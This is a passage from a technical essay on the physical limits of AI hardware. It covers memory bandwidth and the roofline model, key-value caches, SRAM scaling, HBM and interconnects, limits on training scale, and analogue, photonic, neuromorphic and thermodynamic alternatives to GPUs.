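However, the price of the chips is a serious objection to reversible logic. At the 2023 prices above, ten slow H100s would cost $270,000 more than one fast one and save about $2,700 of electricity over five years. Even if each reversible chip cost a tenth as much, ten would only match the price of one fast H100, not counting their extra wires and larger area. Reversible logic makes economic sense for data centres only if chips become very cheap, or if electricity becomes so scarce that its price no longer reflects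 what it is worth to an AI company. It makes more sense for devices that run on small batteries.

### What working chips have shown

Engineers have built adiabatic circuits since the 1990s. *Design of Reversible Computing Systems; Large Logic, Languages, and Circuits* (2023) cites simulations showing about a tenfold energy saving and measurements of a different design showing about a fivefold saving. Those circuits used manufacturing processes from around 2000. Thornton warns that an energy figure for an adiabatic circuit means little without the circuit's speed, because slowing the circuit down improves the figure.

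The most advanced recent attempt is Ice River, a test chip from the London company Vaire Computing. In an August 2025 test, it used about 30% less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Michael Frank, who led the 2020 design and now works at Vaire, says Ice River is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that recovers energy.

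Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines a recovery factor $R_f$ as the energy the logic uses in a cycle divided by the energy that turns into heat, so the share of energy recovered is $1 - 1/R_f$. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives factors of 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors, at 500 million cycles a second. The adder therefore recovered 29% of its energy and the array 44%. Simulations had predicted 50%.

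A factor of 1.41 equals about one year of ordinary chip progress at 40% a year. Ice River also used an old 22-nanometre process and contained only simple circuits. In *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*, Hannah Earley, a co-founder of Vaire, told Clarke that the company had concentrated on the power supply and left the logic unoptimised. Vaire intends its second chip to approach competitive speed, power use and area.

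FirstPrinciples reports theoretical estimates of up to a 4,000-fold gain and says Vaire plans to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. Going from a 1.41-fold gain to a tenfold one would need much lower losses in both the power supply and the logic. A useful test would be to build a reversible circuit that multiplies 4-bit matrices, using a recent manufacturing process, and publish its energy per operation, speed and area. If the circuit used a tenth of the energy of Nvidia's circuits but took up twenty times the area for the same speed, it would suit a satellite or a sensor better than a data centre.

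## How moving data holds chips back

Reducing the energy transistors use to switch does little for a chip that spends most of its time waiting for data. When a language model writes a reply to a single user, the arithmetic units of a modern accelerator sit idle more than 99% of the time, because memory can't deliver the model's weights fast enough. Faster memory, larger groups of chips and better software have eased the problem, so GPUs have recently improved much more at running AI agents than in peak speed.

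### The roofline model

An accelerator can't run faster than its arithmetic units allow, or faster than its memory can feed them. The roofline model combines the two limits:

$$\text{speed} = \min(F,\; W \times I),$$

where $F$ is the peak in FLOP/s, $W$ the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and $I$ the number of operations the program does for each byte it reads. On a graph of speed against $I$, the line slopes upward and then goes flat at the peak, like a roof.

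Nvidia's GB300 does 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second and reads 8 terabytes per second, so it needs 625 operations per byte to reach its peak. Suppose it runs a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte. To produce a token for one user, it reads all 70 gigabytes and does 140 billion operations, which is only two per byte. Its speed is therefore at most

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes/s}}{70 \times 10^{9}\ \text{bytes per token}} \approx 114\ \text{tokens per second}.$$

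That is 16 trillion operations per second, or 0.3% of the peak. Doubling the number of arithmetic units wouldn't speed up the reply, but storing each weight in 4 bits would double the limit. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*, a forum post, gets a similar result for a larger model spread over several GPUs. Reading the model's 1.6 terabytes of weights takes 27 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.05 milliseconds, so utilisation is about 0.2%.

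Real chips don't reach the roofline. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) fits a similar model to 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. In the best fit, the GPUs reach 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their memory bandwidth, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The 30% probably understates the bandwidth the memory itself achieves, because it also reflects the time GPUs spend sending data to one another.

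The limit applies to writing a reply, or decoding. Reading the user's prompt, or prefill, is much more efficient because the model already has all the prompt's tokens and can process them together. It therefore uses each weight thousands of times for each read from memory.

### Many users and their caches

Serving users in batches raises the operations a chip performs per byte read, from 2 for one user to 200 for 100 users. If the chip only had to read weights, the GB300 would reach its peak computing speed at about 310 users.

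But each user also has a key-value cache, which users can share only if their conversations begin with the same text. Llama 3 70B, a Meta model of this size, stores about 164,000 numbers in the cache for every token of a conversation. At 8 bits per number, the cache for an 8,000-token conversation takes up 1.3 gigabytes, and the chip rereads all of it for every new token. The GB300's 288 gigabytes of memory can hold the weights and 166 of these caches.

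| Users | Data read per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 GB | 112 | 112 | 0.3% |
| 32 | 112 GB | 71 | 2,300 | 6% |
| 166 | 288 GB | 28 | 4,600 | 13% |

More memory would allow more users, but it wouldn't bring the chip close to its peak. The chip has to read 1.3 gigabytes of cache to produce each token, so at 8 terabytes per second it can't exceed about 6,100 tokens per second, or 17% of its peak, even with unlimited memory. With longer conversations of 32,000 tokens each, only 41 users fit, and the total drops to about 1,150 tokens per second. These figures leave out the arithmetic in attention.

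Developers can shrink the caches by changing the model. Kimi K2.6 has 14 times as many parameters as Llama 3 70B, but by Epoch AI's figures its cache takes about 35 kilobytes per token, roughly a fifth as much as Llama's. Kimi stores a compressed version of the cache and computes attention directly on it, which takes about four times as much arithmetic. This is usually a good trade because the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle.

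Two other techniques use circuits that would otherwise sit idle. In chunked prefill, the chip processes new prompts while it waits for memory during decoding. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass through its weights. Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding triples decoding speed when memory is the bottleneck, and increases total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

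Epoch AI calculates that, with chunked prefill, a rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6 becomes limited by arithmetic at about 870 users with 8,000-token prompts, or 130 users with 25,000-token prompts. A busy service can therefore keep its arithmetic units occupied if most of its prompts are new. AI agents are harder to serve efficiently because they keep returning to the same long context. The chips have already processed that text, so there is little prefill left to keep the arithmetic units busy, but they still have to read the cache for every token they generate.

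### How fast memory has improved

Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. They expect the gap to keep growing. But AI rarely uses 64-bit numbers, so the table compares each chip's peak speed in the shortest number format it supports for AI. The last column shows how many operations the chip must do on each number it reads to reach that peak.

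| Chip | Peak (trillion operations per second) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Memory (GB) | Operations per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 125 (16-bit) | 0.9 | 16 | 280 |
| H100 (2022) | 1,979 (8-bit) | 3.35 | 80 | 590 |
| GB200 (2024) | 10,000 (4-bit) | 8 | 186 | 625 |
| GB300 (2025) | 15,000 (4-bit) | 8 | 288 | 940 |
| Rubin (2026) | 35,000 (4-bit) | 19.2 | 288 | 910 |

From the V100 to Rubin, peak computing speed rose 280-fold, memory bandwidth 21-fold and memory capacity 18-fold. Shorter number formats made up for much of the gap between speed and bandwidth, because a chip can read four 4-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one 16-bit number. The number of operations a chip must perform on each number it reads to reach its peak speed therefore rose only about threefold.

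The latest generation doesn't fit Ma and Patterson's forecast. Rubin has 2.4 times the GB300's memory bandwidth and 2.3 times its 4-bit speed, so the gap between computing speed and bandwidth didn't grow at 4 bits, though it did at 8 bits. Across all AI chips sold, Epoch AI finds that total memory bandwidth is growing 4.1-fold a year, compared with 3.4-fold for computing capacity. Memory capacity per chip is now the weaker point, since Rubin has no more than the GB300.

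Better memory and links have greatly increased the number of agents that chips can run. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The agent figure is from an index that estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens in its cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. By this measure a GB300 is worth eight H200s, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the index. Rubin, the next generation, scores only 2.2 times as high as the GB300, close to its gain in bandwidth. The index estimates what the hardware should achieve with good software. When Epoch AI checked it against the model Kimi K3, a GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput.

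SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* report that memory bandwidth has risen two- to threefold with each GPU generation, while memory latency, the delay before the first data arrive, has not improved. This matters most to users who want very fast replies, because a chip serving only a few users doesn't have enough other work to fill the delay.

### On-chip memory has almost stopped shrinking

A chip reads less from HBM if it can keep more data in SRAM, its on-chip memory. Suppose it multiplies two large matrices and keeps an $s \times s$ block of results on the chip. At each step, it reads $s$ numbers from each matrix, multiplies each number from one by each number from the other, and adds the products to the block. That makes $2s^2$ operations for $2s$ numbers, or $s$ operations per number read. The block holds $s^2$ numbers, so doubling the operations per number read requires four times as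 much SRAM.

Chipmakers used to get that extra memory by shrinking the cells. In TSMC's 5-nanometre process, an SRAM cell occupies 0.021 square micrometres. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm Node* gives 0.0199 for the first 3-nanometre version, only 5% less. The later 3-nanometre version went back to 0.021, and TSMC still uses that size in its 2-nanometre process. By contrast, logic density rose 1.6- to 1.7-fold between the 5- and 3-nanometre processes, according to WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022*.

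An SRAM cell is hard to shrink because it normally consists of six transistors whose strengths have to match closely. Four of them hold the bit, and two connect it to the wires used to read and write it. Random differences between transistors matter more as the transistors get smaller, and a badly matched cell can lose its bit. Building each transistor with fewer fins, the raised channels that carry its current, helped designers shrink logic, but they couldn't do the same for the densest SRAM cells, which already had one fin per transistor.

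TSMC's 2-nanometre on-chip memory (SRAM) is still about 10% denser than the previous generation, but Lapedus, in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, attributes the gain to the circuits around the memory cells. The new transistors leak less when off, so twice as many cells can share one read-out wire, and the memory needs fewer read-out circuits. In *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a forum writer who had been optimistic about chip scaling concedes that the original forecast should have recognised how critical the SRAM problem would be.

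TSMC's new memory holds 38.1 megabits per square millimetre. A chip of 800 square millimetres, nearly the largest that a manufacturer can print in one piece, would hold 3.8 gigabytes if it contained nothing but this memory. The 70-gigabyte model in the earlier example would need 19 such chips, and more if the chips also had to fit circuits for arithmetic.

### Do costs grow with the square of distance?

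On a flat chip, the number of memory cells within reach grows with the square of the distance. This helps large memories, because one with 100 times the capacity has its farthest cell only about ten times as far away. Dettmers instead argues that the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance, which would make large memories impractical to access.

The delay in a bare wire also grows with the square of its length. Doubling the length doubles the wire's resistance and its capacitance, so a signal takes four times as long. Engineers avoid this by dividing long wires into segments and placing small amplifiers, called repeaters, between them. If one segment takes one unit of time, a bare wire ten segments long takes 100 units, while the same wire with repeaters takes ten, plus the delay in the repeaters. Repeaters take up space and use energy, but they make delay roughly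 proportional to distance.

The energy to send a bit is also proportional to distance, because it depends on the wire's capacitance, which grows with length. Energy use jumps when the bit leaves the chip, and the increase depends more on the circuits at each end than on the length of the path. Dettmers's example of caches doesn't show whether delay grows in proportion to distance or to its square, because larger caches would be slower in either case.

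A better geometric argument for Dettmers's position starts from the chip's edge, where HBM connects. Doubling a chip's width and height quadruples the area for arithmetic but only doubles the length of the edge. Arithmetic can therefore outgrow the connections that supply it with data, even if the wires themselves add little overhead.

Dettmers is right that a chip with a peak of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would be useless with today's memory. To reach that peak at Rubin's bandwidth with 8-bit numbers, the chip would have to do about 520,000 operations on every number it read. By the rule in the previous section, it would need hundreds of gigabytes of SRAM to hold its results, and matrices far larger than the 10,000 or so on a side that language models use. On Google's second TPU, from 2017, memory took up 44% of the chip and arithmetic 39%, so Dettmers overstates the imbalance when he says that almost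 all of a chip's area now goes to memory and that arithmetic is trivial by comparison. Memory's share will rise if designers keep the same amount of SRAM on each chip, because SRAM scaling has stalled.

### Faster and larger memory

The most straightforward remedy is better HBM. Each stack of the previous generation, HBM3E, has 1,024 data connections, each carrying up to 9.8 gigabits per second. HBM4 has a standard speed of 8 gigabits per second per connection, so its extra bandwidth comes from doubling the number of connections to 2,048. Rubin has eight stacks, and each connection has to carry about 9.4 gigabits per second for the chip to reach 19.2 terabytes per second. The 22 terabytes per second that Nvidia first announced would have required 10.7 gigabits per second per connection.

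Those connections are expensive to make, and so are taller stacks. Ma and Patterson report that the price of HBM, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, rose 35% between 2023 and 2025. Ordinary memory had been getting cheaper before a shortage raised all memory prices in 2026. HBM's share of AI chip designers' spending on components rose from half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. The capacity of a single memory chip is also growing more slowly. It used to quadruple every three to six years, but quadrupling from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014 will take more than ten.

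Ma and Patterson, both at Google, suggest stacking flash memory, the kind used in phones and solid-state drives, the way HBM is stacked. By their rough figures, one stack would hold 512 gigabytes instead of 48, with the same bandwidth. It would draw up to twice the power, take microseconds to begin each read, and wear out if a chip wrote to it too often. Flash would suit the weights of a finished model, which never change, but the key-value cache changes with every token and would still need HBM. High-bandwidth flash could let a small system hold a huge model, but it wouldn't make that model reply faster unless the system had more stacks in total.

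Stacking memory directly on top of arithmetic circuits would let the connections cover the chip's whole surface instead of only its edge. A simpler version puts arithmetic in the bottom layer of an HBM stack. This leaves the bandwidth unchanged but cuts the power needed to move data by a factor of two to three, according to Ma and Patterson. Heat is the main difficulty in both versions, because a stack has less surface through which to lose heat than the same chips side by side. Ma and Patterson propose running the arithmetic slowly, which would do little harm in decoding. Such a chip would suit only inference, because training needs far more arithmetic.

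Groq and Cerebras tried to do without HBM. Groq's first chip has 230 megabytes of SRAM, and Cerebras's processor, made from a whole silicon wafer, has 44 gigabytes. SRAM on the chip is extremely fast, so a single user can get replies much more quickly than from a GPU. But the 70-billion-parameter model and the 166 caches in the earlier table would fill about 1,250 Groq chips or seven wafers, whereas one GB300 can hold them all. Ma and Patterson recount that language models soon outgrew the on-chip memory and both companies had to add external memory. On-chip memory still makes sense for customers who will pay a lot for speed.

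### Links between chips

Joining more chips in a fast network lets them share one copy of the weights, which leaves more of each chip's memory for caches. At 4 bits, Kimi K2.6's weights take up 500 gigabytes. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, which leaves room for the caches of about 68 conversations of 262,000 tokens, or 8.5 per GPU. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20.7 terabytes and can hold about 2,200 conversations, or 30 per GPU. Each GPU in the rack has only twice the memory of an H200 but can hold 3.6 times as many conversations.

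Nvidia says its GB300 rack runs up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as the H200. It attributes the gain partly to the 72-GPU network and partly to 4-bit numbers and better software. The comparison sets a minimum speed for each agent, so the gain would probably be smaller for slow, cheap service, as with Nvidia's claims for Rubin.

Larger networks also add delays. When a model's layers are split across chips, the chips must exchange partial results before each layer can continue. If a model has 100 layers, exchanges results twice in each, and waits 9 microseconds for every exchange, the delays add up to 1.8 milliseconds per token. That would limit each user to about 560 tokens per second, however fast the memory was. Ma and Patterson point out that these messages are small, so inference needs low latency more than high bandwidth, which designers of AI networks have concentrated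 on. They suggest network layouts with fewer intermediate stops, and switches that add up partial results on the way. They also suggest using an old result or made-up data when a message is late, if the model's answers don't suffer.

Optical links allow a fast network to extend beyond one rack, because copper cables can carry such fast signals only a metre or two. But converting electrical signals to light and back takes power. When Nvidia introduced the GB200 rack in 2024, it said that using optical links inside the rack would have drawn another 20 kilowatts, about a sixth of the rack's power. Placing the converters next to the chip reduces the power they need, but makes a failed converter harder to replace. Light in a glass fibre travels at about the same speed as a signal in copper, so optical links improve reach and bandwidth but don't reduce delay much.

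### How far one training run can spread

Training processes millions of tokens at once, so each weight gets plenty of use and memory bandwidth is less of a problem. The difficulty is dividing one run among a huge number of chips. Developers have four main ways of doing it:

- Data parallelism gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and different text. The groups combine their changes to the weights once per training step, for which each has to receive about two numbers per parameter.
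- Pipeline parallelism gives each group different layers, and the groups pass their results along like workers on an assembly line.
- Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications, so chips have to communicate after every one or two of them.
- Expert parallelism puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips.

Large training runs combine several kinds of parallelism. Falcon 180B was trained on 4,096 GPUs, using 64-way data parallelism with 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism within each copy of the model.

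Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate how large a training run can get if it has to finish in three months. A larger model needs more training steps, so each step has to take less time. Developers can speed up each step by using more chips, but each chip then gets a smaller piece of every matrix. Smaller pieces involve less arithmetic per number moved, and eventually the chips spend more time moving data than computing. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts that point at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for H100s and the usual methods.

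Beyond it, a developer could continue at lower utilisation until reaching a "latency wall", where even infinitely many chips couldn't finish in time. Suppose a model with $N$ parameters trains on $20N$ tokens, a common rule for making the best use of compute, in batches of $B$ tokens. It needs $20N/B$ steps, and each step passes forwards and backwards through $n$ layers with two exchanges per layer each way. If each exchange takes a time $t$ and the whole run lasts $T$,

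$$N \le \frac{T\,B}{80\,n\,t}.$$

If training lasts three months, each batch has 4 million tokens, the model has 120 layers and each data exchange takes 9 microseconds, the largest model that can be trained has about 400 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Both limits depend heavily on batch size. Larger batches mean fewer steps, but past a certain size the model learns less from each additional token. According to a study published just before Erdil's estimate, useful batch sizes grow faster than he had assumed, and using that result raises the first limit from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Faster links between servers would also help. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that they would allow efficient runs of about 10³⁰ FLOP, and Nvidia's 72-GPU racks are a step in that direction. The lower limit is therefore probably out of date. However, the calculation is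 optimistic in other ways, since it assumes that every expert gets an equal share of the work, and Llama 4 Behemoth had trouble with communication at only 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Training runs are still some way below even the original limit. A leading model of 2026 is estimated to use 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a fifteenth of the limit, so training compute growing fivefold a year would take about 20 months to reach it. Starting from Grok 4, the largest run with a well-known figure (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate), it would take about 27 months at the same rate.

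Distance between data centres matters less than these figures might suggest. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* concludes that a 10-gigawatt run could use 23 sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel that far. That is too slow for tensor parallelism, which needs an exchange every few microseconds, but data parallelism needs only one per step. A three-month run on 10 trillion tokens, in batches of 4 million, has 2.5 million steps of about three seconds each. At the efficiency of Nvidia's Rubin site, with 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, 10 gigawatts would deliver 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP over the three months, which already exceeds Erdil's first limit.

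Home internet connections are far too slow for ordinary data parallelism, which would require sending one 16-bit number for each of the model's parameters at every training step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* gives a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second. At that speed, each transfer would take more than seven hours for a 100-billion-parameter model. Methods that communicate less often could make training over home connections possible at the scale of the largest models, but Epoch AI doubts that anyone will gather enough volunteers' computers this decade.

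The biggest uncertainty for runs in data centres is how large a batch can get before it wastes compute. Epoch AI suspects that the leading laboratories have already measured this but not published the results. A published three-month run of 10²⁹ FLOP at 40% utilisation would prove the original limit too low. If utilisation fell sharply above 10²⁸ FLOP despite larger batches and faster links, buying more chips would bring much less progress than it has so far.

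## Whether unconventional hardware can replace digital chips

Most alternatives to digital accelerators try to avoid moving data by computing where they store it. Many also use physical processes for part of the arithmetic. For example, currents add up in a shared wire, and electrical noise can supply random samples. Published estimates of the energy saving range from twofold to a millionfold, with the largest coming from simulations of very small models. Nobody has yet shown an unconventional chip running a leading model more cheaply than GPUs.

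### Why a hundredfold gain in multiplication shrinks

Suppose multiplication takes a share $f$ of a system's energy, and a new device does it $g$ times as efficiently. If nothing else changes, the efficiency of the whole system improves by a factor of

$$G = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/g}.$$

Amdahl's law applies to energy as well as time. If multiplication takes half of a system's energy, a multiplier that uses a hundredth as much energy makes the whole system only 1.98 times as efficient.

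How a chip's energy use splits between memory and arithmetic depends on how often it uses each number it reads. Reading a 4-bit weight from today's memory takes about 20,000 femtojoules. Multiplying by that weight and adding the result to a total takes roughly 120 femtojoules on Nvidia's Rubin. A chip serving one user needs a full read for each multiplication, while a chip serving 300 users at once spreads the energy of one read over 300 multiplications.

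| Users in the batch | Reading (fJ per multiply-add) | Arithmetic (fJ) | Gain from a 100× better multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 120 | 1.006× |
| 300 | 67 | 120 | 2.8× |
| 1,000 | 20 | 120 | 6.6× |

Even the last figure is optimistic. If key-value caches, networking and cooling added another 50 femtojoules, it would fall to 2.7.

Mamaluy and colleagues give higher energy figures that lead to the same conclusion. They put a digital multiply-add at 0.1 to 5 picojoules in logic alone, and an operation in a whole accelerator system at 10 to 100 picojoules. By those numbers, the multiply-add takes at most half the energy, so eliminating that energy entirely would at most double the system's efficiency. A new device also has to remove most of the memory reads.

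### Analogue in-memory computing

An analogue in-memory chip stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell, which measures how easily current flows through it. The chip applies each input as a voltage. Current equals voltage times conductance, so the cell does the multiplication itself. The cells in a column share a wire, where their currents add up:

$$I_j = \sum_i V_i\, G_{ij}.$$

With inputs of 0.1 and 0.2 volts and conductances of 2 and 3 microsiemens, the wire carries 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 microamperes. An array of 64 by 64 cells does 4,096 multiply-adds at once without reading out any weights.

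The result is a current, though, and the rest of the computer needs a digital number. Each column therefore needs an analogue-to-digital converter. If a cell uses $E_c$ per multiply-add, a conversion uses $E_A$ and the column has $N$ cells, the energy per multiply-add is

$$E = E_c + \frac{E_A}{N}.$$

Suppose a cell uses 1 femtojoule per multiply-add and converting a column's sum to digital form uses 2,000. With 64 cells in a column, conversion adds 31 femtojoules to each multiply-add and accounts for 97% of the energy, so more efficient cells would save very little. A column of 1,024 cells would cut the conversion energy to 2 femtojoules per multiply-add, but voltage drops along the longer wire distort the sum, and adding more numbers requires a more precise converter.

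Engineers have built such chips, including one that Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM described in 2023 in *An analog-AI chip for speech recognition and transcription*. They spread a network with 45 million weights over five chips, and a single chip reached up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule, several times the H100's 8-bit efficiency. Rubin has since reached 7.6 to 9.7 trillion at 8 bits and 15 to 19 trillion at 4 bits, so most of that advantage is gone.

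For language models, the most striking claim concerns attention. Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2024), in *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models*, designed a circuit that avoids conventional converters. The work appeared in the journal Nature Computational Science in 2025. The circuit keeps the key-value cache in "gain cells", which hold each number as the charge on a tiny capacitor, and it computes attention in four steps:

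1. The current token's query arrives as voltage pulses of up to 15 nanoseconds. A longer pulse represents a larger number.
2. Each cell passes a current that depends on its stored key for as long as the pulse lasts, so the charge it delivers is roughly the product of the two. A shared wire adds up the charges.
3. Another circuit turns each total into a new pulse, or into no pulse if the total is negative. This replaces softmax, the function that normally turns attention scores into weights.
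4. The new pulses drive a second array, which holds the values. Digital counters time the pulses that come out.

In the team's circuit simulations, one attention head uses 6.1 nanojoules per token. The two arrays and their pulse circuits use 1.8 nanojoules, and digital control and routing use 4. Even if the analogue part used no energy, the total would fall by only 30%.

Leroux and colleagues report that their simulated circuit uses 40,000 times less energy for attention than they measured on a Jetson Nano, a small embedded Nvidia GPU, and 90,000 times less than on an RTX 4090, an Nvidia gaming card. But the GPUs had very little work to do. An attention head that attends to 1,024 tokens does about 262,000 operations, so the analogue design uses 23 femtojoules per operation. The comparison implies that the RTX 4090 used about 2 million femtojoules per operation, some 3,000 times what an H100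 uses at its 16-bit peak.

A GPU running a large model would do much better. Llama 3 70B uses each cached number for eight queries, so each read from memory supports 16 operations. That works out at about 1,250 femtojoules per operation with 4-bit numbers. The analogue circuit would still be roughly 50 times as efficient at attention, mostly because it leaves the cache in place.

Finding room for the cache is harder. The paper's most compact layout needs about half a square millimetre to store 131,000 numbers. At that density, the cache for one 8,000-token conversation with Llama 3 70B would cover 5,000 square millimetres, about the area of six of the largest chips a manufacturer can print. One GB300 holds the model and the caches for 166 such conversations. Stacking cells in layers could shrink the area considerably.

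The compact layout also assumes a new kind of transistor made from metal oxides, but the energy figures come from simulations of ordinary silicon. Charge leaks out of the silicon cells with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, so at 100 tokens per second a cell would lose 86% of its charge before the next token. Oxide cells can hold their charge for seconds.

The largest language model in the study was GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which ran in a software simulation of the circuit. After retraining, it scored close to the ordinary version on most tests, though on one that involves predicting the missing last word of a passage, it scored 28% instead of 33%. Attention made up only about 13% of the model's arithmetic at this length of text. If energy use were proportional to arithmetic, eliminating attention's energy use would improve the whole model's efficiency by just 15%, so the remaining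 layers need efficient hardware too.

### Photonic computing

A photonic chip represents a number by the brightness of a beam of light. A modulator multiplies it by a second number by letting through that fraction of the light. If the beam starts at half its full brightness and the modulator lets 40% through, 20% of full brightness is left, which is the product of 0.5 and 0.4. A detector adds the products by collecting several beams and turning their total brightness into a current.

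Light generates almost no heat as it travels, and beams can cross a chip very quickly. Precision has a cost, however. Photons arrive at random, so a detector that expects $n$ of them sees a variation of about $\sqrt{n}$. To distinguish $2^k$ levels of brightness, it needs roughly

$$\frac{n}{\sqrt{n}} = 2^k \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = 4^k$$

photons. Eight bits take about 65,000 photons, or 9 femtojoules of infrared light, and every further bit takes four times as much. One detector reading can serve a sum of many products, so the light itself need not be expensive. The electronics around it are a bigger problem, because the chip has to convert every input into light and every result back into a digital number.

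The American photonics company Lightmatter published the most complete demonstration in Nature in April 2025. *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration*, by Ahmed and colleagues, describes a processor that combines six chips in one package. It ran ResNet, an image-recognition network, and BERT, a 2018 language model whose standard version has 110 million parameters. It also played Atari games. Earlier photonic chips were too imprecise for anything but simplified tasks, but this one came close to the accuracy of digital hardware on many workloads without special retraining.

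These were measurements on a working chip, which makes the energy figures particularly useful. The processor did 65.5 trillion operations per second with 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light. That is

$$\frac{65.5 \times 10^{12}}{79.6} \approx 0.82 \times 10^{12}\ \text{operations per joule}.$$

The photonic processor used a 16-bit format in which groups of numbers share a scaling factor. It was less efficient than the H100, a GPU that was already three years old. At 16 bits, the H100 reaches 1.4 trillion operations per joule and Rubin reaches 1.7 to 2.2 trillion. Light made up only 2% of the photonic processor's power, so improving the optical part alone could save at most 2%.

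Larger optical arrays would spread each conversion over more multiplications. But optical components are hard to shrink below the wavelength of light, which is about 1.5 micrometres in these chips, and modern transistors are far smaller than that. Lightmatter's processor has about a million photonic components and 50 billion transistors. A photonic chip also has to get its weights from memory, so it doesn't reduce the memory reads that dominate when a chip serves few users. *AI+HW 2035*, the 2026 roadmap, still places photonic accelerators six to ten years away. To compete today, a photonic accelerator would have to exceed 2 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, with every conversion included, while running a model too large for its on-chip memory.

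### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain, whose neurons are inactive most of the time. Each artificial neuron adds up its input until the total crosses a threshold, then sends a signal to the neurons it connects to. A neuron that sends no signal causes no multiplications or memory reads. If only 10% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer are active, the chip needs about 410 of the 4,096 columns of the next layer's weights.

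A GPU could skip the same weights in principle, but batching makes this much less useful. Different users activate different neurons. If each user activates a random 10%, the share of weights that at least one of $b$ users needs is

$$1 - 0.9^b,$$

which is 97% for 32 users. The GPU has to read nearly everything anyway, and it shares the cost among all of them. Silence therefore saves the most energy when a chip has only one user.

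Intel's Loihi 2 is the best-known research chip of this kind. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Shrestha, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a 370-million-parameter language model to it. They chose an unusual model whose weights are mostly −1, 0 or 1, so additions replace multiplications. The model also carries a fixed-size memory from token to token instead of a growing key-value cache.

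In their preliminary results, the model on Loihi 2 had up to three times the throughput of transformer models on a small GPU for robots and other devices, with half the energy. This is much less than the hundredfold gain people often expect from brain-like chips. Some of the gain comes from the change of model, which could run on other hardware too, so measuring the chip's contribution would require running the same model on both chips. In tests on a GPU, the researchers stored the model in the short number formats Loihi 2 needs without losing accuracy.

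Mamaluy and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that low throughput is still a problem for neuromorphic chips. Most of these chips are ordinary digital CMOS, so they face the same physical limits as a GPU. Any saving has to come from doing less work or moving less data, and its size depends on the task. They are poorly suited to dense matrix multiplication, which dominates training.

Olin-Ammentorp goes further and argues that neuromorphic engineers should stop concentrating on more energy-efficient multiplication. If each spike counts as one operation, which is the low end of Carlsmith's range, the brain does 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule. Most of the 170 accelerators in a survey he uses are less efficient than the brain by this count, but a few that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers reach its range, and so does Rubin. GPU companies are already improving the efficiency of multiplication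 as fast as they can.

He sees better opportunities in cheap, dense memory next to the arithmetic circuits, in devices that learn as they run, and in avoiding conversions between analogue and digital signals. For data centres, no neuromorphic system has yet been shown to run a large model with less energy per token than a GPU serving a full batch of users.

### Thermodynamic and probabilistic chips

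Many AI models need random samples. Image generators, for example, usually start from random noise and remove it step by step. A digital chip spends energy suppressing the noise in its transistors, then does extra arithmetic to produce numbers that look random. Thermodynamic chips instead use the noise directly to generate random samples.

Their basic component is the probabilistic bit, or p-bit, a circuit whose output flickers between two states. An input voltage controls how much time it spends in each. In a network of p-bits, every one responds to its neighbours:

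$$P(x_i = +1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_i}}, \qquad z_i = 2\beta\Big(\sum_j J_{ij}x_j + h_i\Big).$$

Here $x_j$ is the state of a neighbour (+1 or −1), $J_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection, $h_i$ is a built-in bias, and $\beta$ is a constant that sets how strongly these influences outweigh chance. If $z_i$ is 1, the p-bit is +1 about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the connections, which are the model's parameters, until the network often settles into patterns that resemble the data.

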